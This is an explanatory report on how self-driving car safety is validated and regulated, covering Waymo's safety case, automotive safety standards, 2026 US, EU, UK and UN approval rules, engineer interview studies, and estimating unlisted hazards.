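For each criterion in its safety case, Waymo claims to have an explicit test of how the car will drive without a human. It supports this by also claiming that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it.

To assess collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with NIEON, a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already watching the conflict. The software has to do at least as well as the model in each group of scenarios. Waymo also has to explain why an attentive driver is the right benchmark, and show that the scenarios cover enough of what the car will meet and that the simulated results can be trusted.

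Waymo's safety case presents each argument in a table row, in ordinary language, with a link to internal evidence. The row also lists the argument's limits and the alternatives that Waymo rejected. One such limit is that the tests include only conflicts started by other road users. Even a perfect result would not show how often the Waymo car starts a conflict itself, so other criteria have to cover that.

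Before each review, experts use their judgement to choose the benchmark and set the target. The 2025 paper gives no numerical targets. Judgement matters most when Waymo combines the results, because it has no formula for adding up a good collision forecast, a mediocre score on traffic rules and an unresolved software bug. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total of the risks is "not currently achievable" for a system this complex. No criterion automatically outranks the others. Waymo seldom declares the risk unreasonable because of one failed indicator, though single events have blocked whole releases.

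The person responsible for each method reports on the new release. A committee of senior leaders then drafts a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether the release is ready and sets the mileage limits. Two competent boards could reach different decisions from the same reports, and an outsider who does not know the targets could not tell which was right.

The criteria also don't guarantee that a review will catch a fault of a kind they cover. They cover the rules of the road, which include rules on passing a stopped school bus. Waymo published the criteria in May 2025, and the software release behind its school-bus recall dates from that August.

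### What the three standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. The newer ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, as when a correctly installed detector with a working camera misses a pedestrian against low sun. Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to reduce the known weaknesses of this kind and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

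The developer sets an acceptance criterion and a validation target to judge what is acceptable. For example, the criterion might be at most one crash of a certain kind in 10 million miles. A suitable validation target would then be 30 million representative miles without such a crash, by the rule of three. The standard leaves the choice of numbers to the developer, so two companies can follow it and accept different levels of risk.

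UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address and calls for developers to state the limits of their arguments, but it doesn't prescribe how to structure the case. Favarò and colleagues point out that the quality of the argument, good or poor, does not imply the same quality in the driving system.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers components in road vehicles that use artificial intelligence. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for each such component, specify and check the data used to train and test it, argue that its remaining errors are tolerable, and monitor it in use. The training set therefore becomes part of the safety argument. The National Academies describe training data as the specification of a learned component, because no line of code in a pedestrian detector, for example, defines a pedestrian.

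The National Academies found that engineers still need better tools for writing such a specification. Mathematical verification can't yet replace it. Researchers mostly use small image collections to benchmark methods for proving properties of neural networks, and the committee judged those methods orders of magnitude behind current perception models. Many of the proofs also cover only simple changes to an image, and a change in the weather is hard to express that way.

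### Approval rules at the end of 2026

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a defect. Federal vehicle standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but not yet how driving software should behave. The government was developing requirements for that behavior in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

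The federal government is removing obstacles to cars without manual controls. In June, the Department of Transportation proposed ending the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. In July, Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, obtained the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Neither step measures how well a car drives. States can add their own conditions, and California used this power to bar Waymo from its freeways.

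In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Under the EU's 2022 rules, manufacturers of fully automated vehicles must have a safety management system, show that their virtual tests are valid, and report data from vehicles in use. A small-series scheme limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year, about a third of the number of cars covered by Waymo's November recalls (4,488).

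*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. Their top speed is 30 kilometres an hour, and they must avoid colliding with anyone or anything in their path. Testers place an object on the car's route in up to eight kinds of position, including behind a curve and on a ramp. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A system that could detect only standing adults would therefore face an easier test than one that could detect a crawling child, unless the authority objected. The authority sets the pass marks and can demand more scenarios.

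Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises self-driving vehicles. The Act's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into effect from the second half of 2027.

The United Nations vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, a data recorder in each vehicle and continuous monitoring after release. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case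 as central to the draft. GlobalAutoRegs' record of the meeting shows that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely on these elements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The forum adopted two versions because its members belong to different treaties. One version is a regulation under a treaty whose parties recognise each other's approvals. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave those parties six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The other version, a global technical regulation, takes effect in the United States only if the government writes it into federal rules. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited public comment on the draft.

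The two texts will let regulators see far more of a company's reasoning than US federal rules do now. Whether that makes cars safer depends on how well auditors can challenge what they are given. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

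### What engineers report from practice

Interviews and surveys supplement published procedures by showing where engineers struggle in practice. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) reviews reports from many industries and finds difficulties at every stage, from collecting data to updating a model in use. The paper includes no interviews of its own but cites several industry surveys. In one survey of 2,473 organisations, a significant share of attempted AI projects had failed, and the main reasons given were a lack of expertise, biased data and high costs.

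Paleyes and colleagues also describe a problem specific to machines that act. A real robot can't safely explore dangerous states, so its training data include few of them, and the robot doesn't learn to recognise or respond to danger.

In 2023, Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who built critical machine-learning systems for cars and telecommunications, and identified 17 challenges in specifying training data and runtime monitors. The same year, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies working on automotive perception. The interviewees had trouble writing requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and the operational design domain (ODD) instead. They also found it hard to specify rare cases, data and annotations, and to detect when a car was leaving its ODD.

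Many engineers use simulation without fully trusting it. Afzal and colleagues surveyed 82 robot developers in 2020, and 84 per cent had used simulation for testing. Their complaints included the gap between simulation and reality, results that changed when they repeated a test, and the cost. In 2022 Lou and colleagues interviewed developers at ten automated-driving companies and surveyed 100 more. Their needs included faster simulation tests and help finding unexpected scenarios.

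In 2022, Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in fields that included automated vehicles, chatbots and finance. The engineers described releasing models in stages and adding failures from live use to their test data. Adding a failure to the test data guards against repeating it in the next release, but someone has to notice it first.

These studies are good evidence that the difficulties exist, because people at different companies described similar ones. They can't show how common each difficulty is, since the samples are small and the participants volunteered. Most of the answers also predate the recent spread of end-to-end driving networks and vision-language-action models, which have fewer intermediate outputs that engineers could write requirements for.

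### A company arguing its own case

A company that writes its own safety case has a strong interest in concluding that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned that such cases encourage confirmation bias, because the people writing them look for evidence that supports that conclusion. If the company writes the case after the engineering is finished, it can simply collect the favourable results.

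Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the criticism. Waymo had safety specialists write the case who had not developed the methods they were assessing, and it added the columns for limits and rejected alternatives to its argument tables. Another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. These precautions are sensible, but everyone involved still works for Waymo, and the two papers describe the method without publishing the completed case.

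Handing the whole assessment to outsiders would also create a problem, because the operator usually holds the most complete record of mileage, sensor data and the circumstances of each failure, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Public records can't replace that record. In California, for example, companies testing automated cars have reported how often automated driving was interrupted, but each chose its own routes and conditions, so a company that tested on harder streets could look worse than one with a poorer system.

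Lin and colleagues conclude that evidence from operators can be valid if the operators disclose their definitions and assumptions and, where possible, let others repeat the analysis. The insurers' study of Waymo's crashes came close to this standard and confirmed a large reduction in crashes, but it covered cars already in service. Before a release, outsiders can make a similar check only if they have access to the company's evidence, which the European and United Nations rules require to some extent.

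### Hazards nobody listed

A scenario catalogue, like the simulators that estimate crash rates, contains only what somebody has recorded or imagined. According to the National Academies, a key challenge is that designers can't easily anticipate how something new will enter the operating domain.

Developers reply that they also measure how complete the catalogue is. Waymo tracks how often it discovers new kinds of situation that could cause serious injury. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, shows what such a record can reveal. If engineers have sorted $n$ dangerous encounters into types, and $N_1$ of those types have appeared exactly once, then

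$$\Pr(\text{the next encounter is of a new type})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If 10 types appear only once in 2,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of an unlisted type is about 0.5 per cent. A fleet that had 20,000 such encounters a week would still meet unlisted types about 100 times a week.

Many of those encounters would end safely, because a car that can track objects and brake does not need a separate rule for each situation. Staged release and monitoring are meant to catch the rest while few cars are deployed, though this exposes other road users to some of the risk. The estimate also assumes that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones. It is least reliable when a company enters a new city or starts driving on freeways, which is also when the company most needs to know which situations are missing from its catalogue.
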